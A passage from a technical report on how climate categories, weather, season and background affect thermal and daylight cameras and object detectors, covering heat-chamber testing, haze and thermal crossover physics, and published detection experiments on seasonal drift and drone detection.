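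Heat can also leave a deposit on the optics. Intertek's *Demonstrating Environmental Readiness for Military and Defense Equipment* describes how the compounds that seal electronic parts give off vapour when hot and contaminate optical or sensor surfaces. This could happen while a camera is in storage, and the deposit would remain after the camera cooled.

Many processors slow down when they get too hot. Suppose a recogniser's processor runs 45°C hotter than the air around it and slows down at 95°C. In 20°C air it runs at 65°C. In 49°C air it reaches 94°C, and a dusty filter that reduces the flow of cooling air is enough to push it over the limit. Ice can also reduce this flow, as Dayton T. Brown points out.

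A slower processor should not change the model's answer for any single image, but it processes fewer images. If the rate falls from 30 images a second to 10, a truck moving at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres between images instead of half a metre. Software that tracks objects across images may then lose the truck or count it twice.

### A thermal camera in a 49°C chamber

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a thermal camera and its recogniser work at 49°C. The laboratory can supply the recogniser's input in two ways, which test different parts of the system.

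One check is to replay stored images. The tester feeds 1,000 recorded thermal images directly into the computer at room temperature and saves every box, label and confidence score. After the chamber heats up and the equipment stabilises, the tester feeds in the same images again. The two sets of results should match. Some processors add numbers in a slightly different order on each run, which can change the last decimal places of a score, so the tester should repeat the room-temperature run a few times to measure the normal variation. The tester also records how long each image takes to process. At 30 images a second, the set takes about half a minute, well inside the 15-minute limit.

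Replay tests the processor, memory and software but bypasses the lens and detector, so a camera with a badly blurred lens could pass. The other way is to point the camera at a fixed target, such as a metal plate with a truck-shaped opening and a warmer plate behind it. Heaters keep the two plates a set number of degrees apart. Without them, both plates would drift towards the chamber's 49°C and the truck would fade from view. The target can't stand outside the chamber behind ordinary glass, because the glass blocks the infrared that the camera detects.

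A tester who uses only high-contrast targets could pass a camera that fails on faint ones. Suppose the camera's noise is equivalent to 0.05°C at room temperature and 0.1°C when hot. If a truck shape is 5°C warmer than its background, the contrast is still 50 times the noise in the hot camera, and the recogniser will probably find it. With a shape only 0.3°C warmer, the contrast drops from six times the noise to three, and the recogniser may miss it.

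Using the two arrangements together helps to locate a fault. If the results change with the fixed target but not with replay, the problem is in the lens, the detector or the calibration. If replay slows down or gives different answers, the problem is in the computer.

If the equipment passes both, the agency knows that at 49°C it produces the same output from the same input as at room temperature, and at an acceptable speed. A desert trial would show this much less clearly, because outdoors the scene changes along with the temperature and a missed truck could have many causes.

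Passing the test does not show that the recogniser's output is correct. A recogniser that labelled every image "truck" would give identical results at both temperatures and pass. If a better one finds 70 percent of the trucks in images of Maryland woodland at both temperatures, it could still find 80 percent or 30 percent of the trucks on desert sand.

Replaying desert images instead would show how the recogniser handles desert scenes, but the tester could do that on a desktop computer. The chamber adds evidence only where heat and scene interact, as when heat makes the camera noisy and the target is faint. Images recorded by a cool camera don't contain that noise. The tester could measure the hot camera's blur and noise in the chamber, add them to desert images and run the recogniser again, but the result would depend on how closely the added defects matched the real ones.

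### From the laboratory to service

In Part One of MIL-STD-810H, the Department of Defense warns users to be cautious about extrapolating laboratory results to service, because laboratories leave out many natural stresses and cannot reproduce all the ways stresses combine. In a history quoted in the Journal of the IEST, Egbert writes that tests in arctic, desert and tropical sites have "uncovered numerous critical problems not found during laboratory testing", and he recommends using both laboratory and field tests.

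Egbert was writing about equipment in general, so his warning applies even to hardware faults, which chambers are good at finding. A humidity chamber reproduces the temperature and moisture of a tropical site but not its insects or microbial growth, either of which could obscure a camera's window. He also found that a chamber exposure equivalent to a certain time outdoors for one item might not be for another. An agency with a good result for one camera therefore can't assume that the same number of cycles represents the same length of service for a different model.

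## Why can scenes within one climate category look so different to a sensor?

A climatic design category limits the air temperature, but an image depends mainly on the light, the air between camera and target, and the surfaces in view. These can vary widely within one category, most of all in Basic, which includes both the humid tropics and most of the middle latitudes. The table compares four scenes within Basic. The air and sunlight values are from the Department of Defense's daily cycles, and the last two columns describe what a camera would probably record.

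| Scene | Air | Sunlight (watts per square metre) | Daylight camera | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainforest floor under cloud | 24°C, 95% humidity | Negligible | Dim, even light, with leaves hiding much of a truck | Leaves, soil and a parked truck at almost the same temperature |
| Southern Spain, summer noon | 42°C, 18% humidity | 1,120 | Pale, dry ground and a short, dark shadow | Hot ground and rocks, perhaps as warm as the truck |
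| Central Germany, freezing fog at dawn | −4°C, 100% humidity | Negligible | Grey blur beyond a couple of hundred metres | Faint or missing distant objects |
| Northern European field under snow, winter noon | −21°C, near 100% humidity | Negligible | Dark truck on white ground, unless snow covers the truck too | Even, cold ground on which a running engine stands out |

The rainforest has the mildest temperature of the four, but it could be the hardest place for a recogniser because much of the truck is hidden.

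### Sun height and surfaces

On a clear midsummer day in southern Spain, the noon sun is about 76° above the horizon, and a truck 2.5 metres tall casts a shadow about 0.6 metres long. At 60° north in midwinter, the noon sun is less than 7° high and the same truck's shadow is about 22 metres long. In an image taken from above, that shadow could cover a larger area than the truck. Thick cloud removes nearly all of the shadow, so a recogniser that relies on a dark edge beneath the vehicle loses that cue.

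The ground also determines whether a truck looks light or dark. Dark green paint reflects roughly 10 percent of visible light and fresh snow reflects 80 percent or more, so a dark green truck looks dark against snow. Wet, dark soil also reflects about 10 percent, so the same truck may have almost no contrast with it. Most soils darken when wet, so rain can remove most of the contrast within minutes. Wet roads also reflect the sky and headlights, which adds bright patches to the scene.

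How easily a truck can be seen against snow depends on the light and the truck's color. In a whiteout, an overcast sky removes the shadows, and the snow is about as bright as the sky. According to the U.S. Army Cold Regions Test Center, the horizon disappears and only dark objects remain visible. A green truck would still be visible, but a white one, or a green one covered in fresh snow, might not be.

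### Haze, fog and rain

Haze and fog scatter some of the truck's light away from the camera. They also scatter daylight towards it, which lays a pale veil over the image. The share of the truck's light that reaches the camera is the transmission:

transmission = exp(−3.912 R / V)

R is the distance to the truck. V is the visual range, the greatest distance at which a person can see a large black object against the horizon. The constant assumes that people can detect a contrast of 2 percent, since exp(−3.912) is 0.02. Weather services often use 5 percent, which makes the constant about 3.0, so a tester who takes V from a weather report needs to check which threshold it uses.

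At 500 metres, transmission is about 0.82 when the visual range is 10 km and 0.14 when it is 1 km. Both visual ranges can occur at the same air temperature. Suppose the truck has a brightness of 10 units, the ground behind it 20 and the haze at the horizon 50. Close up, the truck is 50 percent darker than the ground. At 500 metres with a 10 km visual range, the haze adds about 9 units to both, and the truck is 32 percent darker. With a 1 km visual range, the haze adds 43 units, and the truck is only 3 percent darker. Software can stretch the contrast, but this amplifies the camera's noise by the same factor.

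Freezing fog can be much thicker. With a visual range of 200 metres, transmission over 500 metres is about 0.00006, and no processing will recover the truck.

Humidity and the amount of water in the air are both poor guides to visibility. For its design rainfall of 0.6 mm a minute, the Department of Defense lists 1,154 drops about 1 mm across, 260 about 2 mm across and a few dozen larger ones in each cubic metre of air. A drop removes about twice the light that falls on its cross-section, because it also bends some of the passing light aside. Together, the drops cause a loss of about 0.0036 per metre, which gives a visual range of about 1.1 km (3.912 divided by 0.0036).

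That rain contains 1.6 grams of water per cubic metre. A fog with only 0.1 grams, in droplets a hundredth of a millimetre across, would reduce the visual range to about 130 metres, because small droplets have much more surface area for the same amount of water. The relative humidity could be 100 percent in both cases.

The effect also depends on the camera. Haze particles are usually smaller than a micrometre, so they scatter visible light much more than thermal infrared, which has a wavelength of around 10 micrometres. *Battlefield Weather Effects*, a U.S. Army field manual for intelligence staff, says that haze, smoke and dust defeat visible-light systems most easily, but that longer wavelengths show less detail. Fog droplets are often about as large as the thermal wavelength, so a thermal camera loses much of its advantage in fog. Raindrops are far larger than either wavelength and dim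 both kinds of image about equally.

### How air weakens a thermal image

For a thermal camera, contrast is mainly a difference in temperature between the target and its background, and this also shrinks with distance. *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) describes a calculation of the chance that a person using a thermal imager will recognise a target. It begins by reducing the temperature difference according to the range and an attenuation coefficient for the air:

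apparent difference = true difference × exp(−attenuation × range)

The analyst next finds the finest pattern of warm and cool bars that the imager can show at this reduced difference. The smallest difference it can show grows exponentially as the bars get finer. The analyst then works out how many pairs of these bars would fit across the target's height. More pairs mean a higher probability of recognition.

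Suppose a truck 2.5 metres tall is 2 km away and 5°C warmer than its background. The apparent temperature difference is 3.4°C in dry air with an attenuation of 0.2 per kilometre, and 1.5°C in damp air with an attenuation of 0.6. Suppose also that the smallest difference visible to the imager is 0.05°C for very coarse bars and rises by a factor of 2.2 with each extra pair of bars per milliradian. The imager can then resolve about 6.6 pairs across the truck in dry air and 5.3 in damp air. Compared with dry air, damp air reduces the contrast by more than half but the usable detail by only a fifth.

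If the truck is only 0.3°C warmer than its background, the count falls from about 2.2 pairs to 0.9, too few to show the truck's shape. The air therefore matters most when the scene already has little contrast. The calculation is for human viewers. A recogniser could do better or worse, but it would receive the same weakened signal.

### Vegetation and background clutter

An experiment at Grayling, Michigan, shows how much one view can change within a single autumn. *Analysis of Thermal Imagery Collected at Grayling 1* (Rivera, 1994) describes 107 two-hour imaging sessions between mid-September and the end of October 1992. The camera was about 17 metres above the ground and always faced the same site, roughly 150 metres away. The view included a large oak, several evergreens, short grass and a sandy vehicle track.

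The leaves began to turn red by 4 October and were completely red by the 13th. Between the 16th and the 21st, some images had falling snow or snow on the ground and trees, and others had none. The site stayed in the same climate category throughout, and the air was between 0 and 20°C in 83 percent of the sessions. A daylight camera's images from that autumn would include green leaves, red leaves and snow. A vehicle behind the oak would also be easier to see once the tree lost its leaves.

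Temperature varied very little within each thermal image. In 80 percent of those from the long-wave camera, the standard deviation across the scene was no more than 1°C. To a recogniser, a truck with a warm engine would stand out against such an even background, but a cold, parked truck could blend into it.

Clutter is anything in the background that resembles a target or distracts from it. A common measure for small targets is the signal-to-clutter ratio, which is the difference between the target and its surroundings divided by the standard deviation of the surroundings. If a distant truck is 2°C warmer than an even snowfield with a standard deviation of 0.3°C, the ratio is about 6.7. If the truck is 2°C warmer than the average of sunlit scrub and rocks with a standard deviation of 2°C, the ratio is 1. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a review,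 reports that detection becomes extremely difficult below a ratio of 3.

That threshold applies to targets smaller than about 9 by 9 pixels, which have little visible shape. A recogniser can identify a nearer truck by its outline and wheels, so a low ratio matters less. But leaves can do more harm than uneven temperatures, because they hide the outline.

### Thermal crossover

A parked metal truck usually heats and cools faster than the ground, so it is colder than its background at night and warmer in the afternoon. In between, it reaches the same temperature as the ground and its thermal contrast vanishes, which is called thermal crossover.

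In a simple model, the ground and a steel panel both average 20°C over the day and are warmest at 2 p.m., but the ground's temperature varies by 10°C either side of the average and the steel's by 18°C.

| Time | Ground | Steel panel | Steel minus ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. | 10°C | 2°C | −8°C |
| 5 a.m. | 13°C | 7°C | −6°C |
| 8 a.m. | 20°C | 20°C | 0°C |
| 11 a.m. | 27°C | 33°C | +6°C |
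| 2 p.m. | 30°C | 38°C | +8°C |
| 5 p.m. | 27°C | 33°C | +6°C |
| 8 p.m. | 20°C | 20°C | 0°C |
| 11 p.m. | 13°C | 7°C | −6°C |

If the camera shows warm objects as bright, the panel disappears from the image at 8 in the morning, reappears as a bright object, then disappears again at 8 in the evening and is dark overnight. A recogniser trained only on afternoon images would have had no examples of dark panels.

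Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2016), in *Target Detection over the Diurnal Cycle Using a Multispectral Infrared Sensor*, observed this in a 24-hour experiment at Beihang University on a sunny day in March. They put steel, galvanised and wooden plates outdoors and recorded them with a mid-infrared camera from about 100 metres away. They measured contrast as the plate's signal divided by that of the road behind it, so a value of 1 means no contrast.

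| Time | Steel | Galvanised sheet | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 06:50 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 12:30 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| 18:05 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| 21:00 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Both metals nearly vanished soon after sunrise and again just before sunset, but the wood remained distinct from the road. Zhao and colleagues also say the wood's ratio varied between 1.0 and 1.16, which does not match these values, so their evidence on wood is weaker than their evidence on metal. If materials do differ this much, a truck with a steel cab and a wooden cargo bed could lose its contrast one part at a time, and the image a recogniser receives might then show only half the truck.

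Estimates of how long crossover lasts vary greatly. Zhao and colleagues found that it could affect the metal plates for up to four hours, whereas the U.S. Army's field manual describes a few seconds in bright sun and some minutes under cloud. The estimates may differ partly because users need different amounts of contrast. In the simple model, a camera that can detect a difference of 0.03°C loses the panel for less than two minutes at each crossover, while a recogniser that needs a difference of 2°C loses it for nearly two hours.

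Cloud makes the temperatures change more slowly. If it reduces both daily swings to a quarter, a recogniser that needs only a 0.5°C difference also loses the panel for nearly two hours. Wind brings both surfaces closer to the air temperature, and rain and snow cool both, so all three also reduce contrast. An operating vehicle is different because its engine and exhaust stay hot, and according to the manual, rain or snow may even increase its contrast.

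Viewing angle also affects contrast. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods on air-based collection platforms* explains that crossover is less of a problem for a camera on the ground, which often sees the target against a dark horizon. A drone looks down at the target against the ground, where there is much less contrast. Kim and An (2025), in *Contrast-Guided Cross-Modal Distillation for Thermal Object Detection*, say that low contrast and weak fine detail at night cause faults in learned detectors such as duplicate boxes, missed small objects and confusion between classes.

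Modifying the sensor can reduce the problem. At the morning crossover, Zhao and colleagues fitted the camera with a filter that passed only a narrow band of infrared, in which steel and road radiate differently even at the same temperature. The ratio for steel rose from 1.03 to 1.36, but the camera became much less sensitive to small temperature differences.

### Air temperature and thermal contrast

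According to the Department of Defense, sunlit ground is 15 to 30°C hotter than the air, so when the air in southern Spain is at 43°C, the ground could be anywhere from 58 to 73°C. At that same air temperature, a truck roof at 65°C could be up to 7°C warmer than the ground, up to 8°C cooler, or the same temperature.

This also causes problems for software that looks for objects above a fixed temperature. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) describes a search for people in aerial thermal footage. No single temperature always indicates a person, and the ground can exceed a fixed threshold in the heat of the day. The researchers instead selected the hottest 1 percent of the footage, which contained 95 percent of the pixels showing people. This rule would also fail on 58°C ground, because people would be among the coolest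 things in view.

Measurements of a truck in a car park in Adelphi, Maryland, show that the infrared signal a target emits follows air temperature only loosely. For *Calibrated Mid-wave Infrared (IR) (MidIR) and Long-wave IR (LWIR) Stokes*, Gurton and Felton (2008) recorded the truck and several other objects about every half hour during two periods in November 2007, in weather that included clear sky, thick cloud and rain.

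| Period | Air temperature | Average humidity | Long-wave signal from the truck's side (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 November | −1 to 9°C | 64% | 10.7 to 25.0 |
| 12–13 November | 6 to 16°C | 85% | 13.3 to 20.1 |

The truck's strongest signal came in the colder period, so predicting its brightness from air temperature would have put the peaks of the two periods in the wrong order. Sunshine on the truck's side is a likely reason, although the measurements do not isolate the cause. A wooden crate in the same car park varied much less during the colder period, from 10.9 to 16.3. The measurements cover only a few days at one site, and Gurton and Felton were studying the polarisation of infrared light, not recognition.

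### Similar scenes in different categories

Scenes in different categories can also look alike. At night, without artificial light, a daylight camera may record little more in a Spanish field than in Siberia. The moon and cloud affect cameras that amplify faint light, and neither depends on the temperature category. The U.S. Army's manual warns that the light can be too strong for these cameras as well as too weak.

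According to the Department of Defense, blowing snow is common at −10 to −20°C in the colder parts of Basic, and at −23 to −29°C in Cold and severe cold. This temperature difference matters for batteries but probably changes an image of blowing snow very little. Height above the ground has a greater effect. In the department's 1-percent case, about 33 times as much snow passes through a given area at 5 cm as at 1 metre. Snow could hide a truck's wheels but leave its cab visible, and a camera on a mast could have a much better view than one near the ground.

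The Department of Defense says that very few areas are free of sand and dust problems all year. In extreme cold, vehicles can produce fog. Ice fog forms naturally at about −40°C, but the U.S. Army Cold Regions Test Center reports that it also forms at higher sub-zero temperatures if the air holds enough water vapour and particles, and that it may gather over a convoy or over guns as they fire.

Mirages occur in cold places as well as hot ones. Layers of air at different temperatures bend light, which can make a building seem to move or a target disappear. The U.S. Army's manual associates this with high heat but also records it over snow at −32°C, the cold limit of the Basic category.

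A tester can use these similarities. Images of blowing snow from Michigan are useful evidence about blowing snow in Alaska, even though they come from a different category. They can't fully replace Alaskan images, because the trees, light and snow cover may differ.

### What a category does indicate

A category still gives some information about the scene, most clearly at the extremes. Severe cold occurs only at high latitudes, mainly in Siberia and Greenland, so a tester can expect snow or ice in winter and can rule out rainforest. The hot category consists of subtropical deserts, where bare ground is likely and snow is rare. The U.S. Army Materiel Command similarly calls snow and ice important in Alaska and notes that they are absent from the Panama Canal Zone.

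The Basic category gives much less information. A tester who knows only that a place is in Basic cannot tell whether it ever snows there, whether its trees lose their leaves, or how high the sun is at noon in December.

Cold covers a narrower range of conditions than Basic, but it includes parts of the Tibetan Plateau as well as northern Scandinavia. At midwinter noon, the sun is about 35° high at 32° north in Tibet, while at 69° north in Scandinavia it does not rise at all. The U.S. Army Cold Regions Test Center's *Man and Materiel in the Cold Regions* (1978) notes that high mountains in the temperate zone and places at high latitude can have similar temperature extremes but very different sunlight and snowfall. Vegetation within Cold also varies, from the conifer forests of Canada to the dry grasslands of Mongolia, and a truck is much easier to hide in the forest.

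The category depends on the worst month, so it also gives little indication of how a scene looks in the other eleven. Winter extremes in the subarctic fall below −50°C, but the U.S. Army Cold Regions Test Center gives an average daily high of about 20°C for the warmest month. Photographs taken at Fort Greely in July, when the sun sets for only a few hours, would show green leaves and bare ground. A tester who labelled them by category alone would count them as coverage of Cold, even though they contain no snow.

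## What have experiments found about weather, season and recognition accuracy?

Recognition accuracy can change a great deal with season, weather and background within a single climate category. At a harbour in Denmark, which belongs to the Basic category, a detector trained on February images scored 0.79 out of 1 in January and 0.48 in August. A search for experiments on weather, season and recognition found none that reports accuracy by the four categories of the 1979 edition of AR 70-38, so how much accuracy differs between categories is unknown. The search did not focus on military test reports, so such results may exist.

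### How the experiments score a detector

Most of the experiments use a score called mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence value. The box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the box a person drew. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10-pixel boxes, one shifted 2 pixels sideways, share 80 of the 120 pixels they cover, so their overlap is 0.67. The detection is correct if the required overlap is 0.5 and an error if it is 0.75.

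Average precision combines the share of real objects the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, across all confidence thresholds. Mean average precision averages this score over the types of object. Experiments differ in how much a box must overlap the real object to count as correct, so a score of 0.5 in one may reflect better detection than 0.7 in another.

Some experiments also report a miss rate, the share of objects the detector fails to find at one chosen confidence threshold. The miss rate is easier to interpret, but a tester can lower it by accepting boxes with lower confidence scores, which usually produces more false alarms.

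### One harbour through the seasons

The most direct evidence on temperature comes from a fixed thermal camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. For *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (2021) recorded long-wave infrared video there from May to September 2020 and from January to May 2021. They kept a two-minute clip from every half hour, 298 hours in all, and matched the clips to readings from the Danish Meteorological Institute. Because the view stayed the same, changes in accuracy could not come from a change of place.

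Aalborg's climate is well inside the Basic category, which covers −31.7°C to 43.3°C. Even Denmark's record low and high, −31.2°C and 36.4°C, fall within that range.

The researchers trained two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to find people. YOLOv5 belongs to a widely used family of fast detectors that process an image in a single pass. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them. They trained each detector on 100 images from February, the coldest month, which had an average temperature of −0.5°C. They then tested it on 100 images from each of three other months, requiring an overlap of 0.5 between the predicted and labelled boxes.

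| Test month | Average temperature | Average humidity | YOLOv5 score | Faster R-CNN score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | −0.5°C | 90% | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| April | 4.5°C | 97% | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| August | 16.9°C | 79% | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Accuracy did not simply fall as the air warmed. YOLOv5 did about as badly in April, which was only 5°C warmer than the training month, as in August, which was 17°C warmer, and Faster R-CNN did worse in April than in August. With 100 images a month, small differences could be chance, but the drop from January to April is too large for that to be likely.

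Nikolov and colleagues' detector results do not support their conclusion that more varied training images made all their models better and more stable. When trained on 100 images from the coldest day alone, YOLOv5 scored 0.80, 0.54 and 0.52 in the three test months, slightly better than when the 100 images came from the whole of February. Faster R-CNN also did better with images from one day.

Adding 100 images from a week in March raised YOLOv5's scores to 0.87 in January, 0.66 in April and 0.61 in August. The added images doubled the size of the training set and also made it more varied, so the experiment does not show which change raised the scores.

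### What the weather correlations show

Nikolov and colleagues also compared the weather with the detectors' accuracy on individual images. For YOLOv5, temperature and humidity each had a correlation with accuracy of magnitude 0.26. Squaring this shows that a straight-line relationship with either one accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in accuracy. For Faster R-CNN, temperature accounted for 13 percent and humidity for 21 percent. These shares cannot be added together because they overlap, since warm air at the harbour was usually drier. Most of the variation between images came from other sources.

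Temperature correlated more strongly with how the whole image looked. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, on February images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so its error measures how much a scene has changed since February. For the simplest autoencoder, the correlation between this error and temperature was 0.68, so temperature accounted for 46 percent of the variation in error. The harbour looked different in images from warm days, but that was only a weak sign that a detector would miss people.

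The researchers looked for causes with Granger tests, which check whether past values of one quantity improve predictions of another. They ran three versions for each detector. Temperature passed one for YOLOv5 and none for Faster R-CNN. Humidity passed two for YOLOv5 and one for Faster R-CNN. The change between day and night passed none for YOLOv5 and all three for Faster R-CNN. If air temperature had a strong direct effect on detection, the results should be more consistent.

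Even passing a Granger test shows only that one quantity helps to predict another, and a third factor could drive both. Sunlight is an obvious candidate, since it warms the air as well as walls, paving and clothing. The researchers left it out of this analysis because it correlated with the other weather readings. Human activity is another possibility, although it passed no Granger test for either detector. Nikolov and colleagues suspect that weather and daylight affect how many people come to the harbour. When more people are in view, more of them are partly hidden behind others. Summer clothing also changes how warm a person appears on camera.

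### The same camera in later competitions

A 2022 competition used an enlarged version of the Aalborg data. *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,689 clips in which people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles are marked. Teams could train on the coldest day, the coldest week or the whole of February, and the organisers scored them on eight other months. The organisers averaged the scores over ten overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, so they are much lower than those in the first study.

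The table shows the results of training on all of February. The baseline is an ordinary YOLOv5. The winning team used a larger detector and combined its detections across successive images, so that the images before and after a weak detection could support it. The weather averages are from Nikolov and colleagues, who give none for September.

| Test month | Average temperature | Average sunlight (watts per square metre) | Baseline score | Winner's score |
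|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | −0.5°C | 24 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| March | 3.8°C | 99 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| April | 4.5°C | 67 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| May | 10.7°C | 257 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| June | 16.4°C | 256 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| July | 12.9°C | 270 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| August | 16.9°C | 198 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| September | | | 0.18 | 0.48 |

From January to August, the winner's score has a correlation of −0.85 with temperature and −0.92 with sunlight. July was 4°C cooler than August but sunnier, and both detectors did worse in July. The apparent effect of temperature could therefore be an effect of sunlight, but seven months are too few to establish this, especially as temperature and sunlight have a correlation of 0.88 with each other.

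September fits neither explanation well. It usually averages 13 or 14°C in northern Denmark, close to the July figure in the table, but the winner scored nearly twice as high in September as in July. The baseline did poorly in both months. The test set may contain only a few days from September, so the winner's result could reflect what happened to be in view. Still, September was easy for one detector and hard for the other, even though both had the same training images, so the difficulty of a month depends partly on the detector.

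The competition also did not separate the effect of warmth from that of unfamiliarity. All the training images came from the coldest month, so the warmer a test image was, the less it resembled them. Johansen and colleagues found that accuracy fell as temperature rose, but a detector trained on August images might have done worse on January ones. Training one detector on each of those months and testing it on the other would separate the two effects.

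Extra training images from the same month helped mainly in similar conditions. Training on all of February instead of its coldest day raised the winner's score by 0.11 in January but only 0.03 in July. September was again an exception, with a gain of 0.18.

Accuracy also rose with humidity, even though damp air weakens the infrared radiation that a thermal camera detects. Johansen and colleagues suggest that humid days were cloudier, so the sun caused less uneven heating in the scene. Across a harbour front, this may affect accuracy more than the slight loss of signal in the air.

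Newer models have not removed the seasonal effect. Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues (*LTDv2*, 2025) released a version of the Danish data with temperature, humidity and solar radiation for every clip, which should make it easier to separate the effects of temperature and sunlight. Fourteen teams reached the final phase of a 2026 competition on this dataset, and Johansen, Parola and colleagues (*Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge*, 2026) still found failures that depended on the month. Zaben and Islam (*Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection*, 2026) adapted YOLOv11m, a later YOLO model, to these images and attribute the drift to seasonal weather, changes in air temperature and recalibration of the sensor.

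A different approach is to build a model with several specialised parts and select among them according to each image's appearance. *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection via Appearance-Guided Mixture of Experts* (Aakerberg, Nasrollahi and Moeslund, 2026) reports that such a model had the highest peak accuracy on the Danish data and ranked more consistently from month to month than single large models. This is consistent with the earlier results, in which air temperature was a weak predictor of what the detectors would miss.

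### Fog, rain and snow with everything else fixed

Outdoor recordings rarely isolate the effect of one kind of weather, because the light, the background and the target change too. A simulation can hold them constant. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) repeated 15 simulated flights of small drones through three urban scenes in different weather and seasons. The camera and the drone's path stayed the same, so each bad-weather image had a clear-weather counterpart with the drone in the same position.

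The new set has 55,187 daylight-camera images, with rain, fog, rain and fog together, snow or falling leaves, and trees that are green, brown or bare. For the comparison, Lenhard and colleagues used YOLO detectors trained on about 140,000 simulated and 7,800 real images without the added weather. They counted a detection as correct if the predicted and labelled boxes had an overlap of only 0.25.

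Snow did the most harm, lowering the score by about 8 percentage points and raising the miss rate by 15.8 points. Fog lowered the score by 6.2 points and raised the miss rate by 12.7. Rain did less harm, and falling leaves caused more false alarms but had almost no effect on the score. In snow and fog, the share of false detections hardly changed, so the lower scores came mostly from missed drones.

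Some of the loss in snow may come from the season rather than the falling flakes, because the clear-weather originals have spring or summer foliage, while the snow scenes have bare trees and winter light. The figures also combine light and heavy weather. The simulator sets fog on a scale from 0 to 1, not by visual range in metres, so a tester cannot use the 12.7 points to predict how many drones a detector would miss when visibility is 500 metres.

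These simulated scenes do not model air temperature, so the detectors lost accuracy only because the image changed. Rain, fog and snow all occur in the Basic category. The simulation has no night scenes, so its results do not show how darkness ranks against the other conditions.

Training on the new images improved results on some real images. On a public set of long-range drone images with summer and winter scenes, the scores of seven YOLO detectors rose by 10 to 14 percentage points at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The detectors still missed just under half of the drones, almost the same share as before, so the gain came mainly from better-placed boxes and more reliable confidence values. In another test, the researchers replaced general images with weather images while keeping the total number constant. This brought no consistent benefit on the larger public sets, which suggests that weather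 images help more when they are added to varied general images than when they replace them.

### Two real places in summer and winter

Lenhard and colleagues also made real recordings at two urban sites with trees in the background. At each site they kept the camera's position and field of view the same in summer and winter. The detector was designed to detect drones that blend in with trees and buildings. The figures below are for the version trained without the added weather images.

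| Site | Drones missed in summer | Drones missed in winter |
|---|---|---|
| First site | 31% | 21% |
| Second site | 8% | 2.5% |

Detection was easier in winter at both sites. Bare branches probably hid the drone less than leaves did, but a real drone cannot repeat a flight exactly, so differences in its position may also have contributed. At the second site, the detector missed fewer drones in winter but drew less accurate boxes, and its score at an overlap of 0.5 fell from 0.91 to 0.75. A buyer who wants an alarm when a drone appears would prefer the winter result, but it might not suit someone who needs to aim another camera precisely.

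Results differed more between the two sites than between seasons. In summer, the detector missed four times as large a share of drones at the first site as at the second. If the four recordings were made in Germany, where the researchers work, they all fall in the Army's Basic category.

Winter was also easier in these results, but for a different reason than in the Danish ones. The Danish detectors had trained on winter images, whereas this detector trained on simulated images with green trees.

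### Background, crossover and the choice of camera

For thermal cameras, the background can matter more than any of the weather effects above. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) tested the YOLOv8l detector on CST Anti-UAV, a set of about 238,000 long-wave infrared images from 220 video sequences that cover day and night, several seasons and fog. They trained the detector on 120 sequences and tested it on 60 others.

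| Background | Share of training images | Drones missed |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 9% | 12% |
| Sky | 7% | 22% |
| Mountains | 16% | 51% |
| Jungle | 4% | 58% |
| Buildings | 43% | 64% |
| Urban areas | 21% | 68% |

The detector did worst against the two backgrounds most common in its training images. More examples of buildings might still help, but their large share of the training set was not enough to make them easy backgrounds for detection.

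This comparison does not control for the drones' size or distance, which vary between sequences. Size also had a strong effect. The detector missed 71 percent of drones that covered less than 64 pixels and 34 percent of those that covered between 256 and 1,024. The mountain sequences allow a fairer comparison of backgrounds, because open sky and forested slopes appear in the same kind of scene. In those sequences, the detector found drones more reliably against the sky than against the slopes.

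The images also have labels for thermal crossover, which apply to more than half of the drones in the set. The detector missed 65 percent of drones during crossover and 38 percent at other times. The miss rate also rose from 49 to 72 percent when several objects were moving in the background. Lenhard and colleagues caution that they could not fully separate these effects from each other or from the rest of the scene.

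The clearest controlled comparison in this study is between two thermal cameras, one made by InfraTec and the other by FLIR. In a set called Hamburg2, both cameras recorded the same drone flights in the same weather, but with different viewpoints and fields of view. The training images came from a harbour and the test images from a university campus. On the InfraTec test images, a detector trained on InfraTec images scored 0.69, while one trained on FLIR images scored 0.46. On the FLIR test images, the detector trained on InfraTec images did almost as well as the one trained on FLIR images, scoring 0.61 against 0.63. Sorting a test set by climate would put all of these images under the same condition.

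The detector trained on CST Anti-UAV missed 99.9 percent of drones in a third dataset, which was filmed from another drone and shows heat in false colours instead of shades of grey. Lenhard and colleagues think the colours may partly explain the failure, but they could not separate the effect of colour from that of the different viewing angle and scenes.

The choice of model mattered less than the choice of training images. Seven YOLO models trained on the same images scored between 0.65 and 0.76 on the CST Anti-UAV test, while one model trained separately on each of five sets of images scored between 0.13 and 0.75. Even the detector that missed the fewest drones missed 42 percent of them, and 37 percent of its detections were false.

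The sites in CST Anti-UAV have no published climate category, and descriptions such as jungle, mountains and cities are not enough to assign one. If the Hamburg2 recordings come from Hamburg, as the name suggests, they belong to the Basic category, so the loss of 0.23 between cameras occurred within one category.

### Military vehicles in the desert

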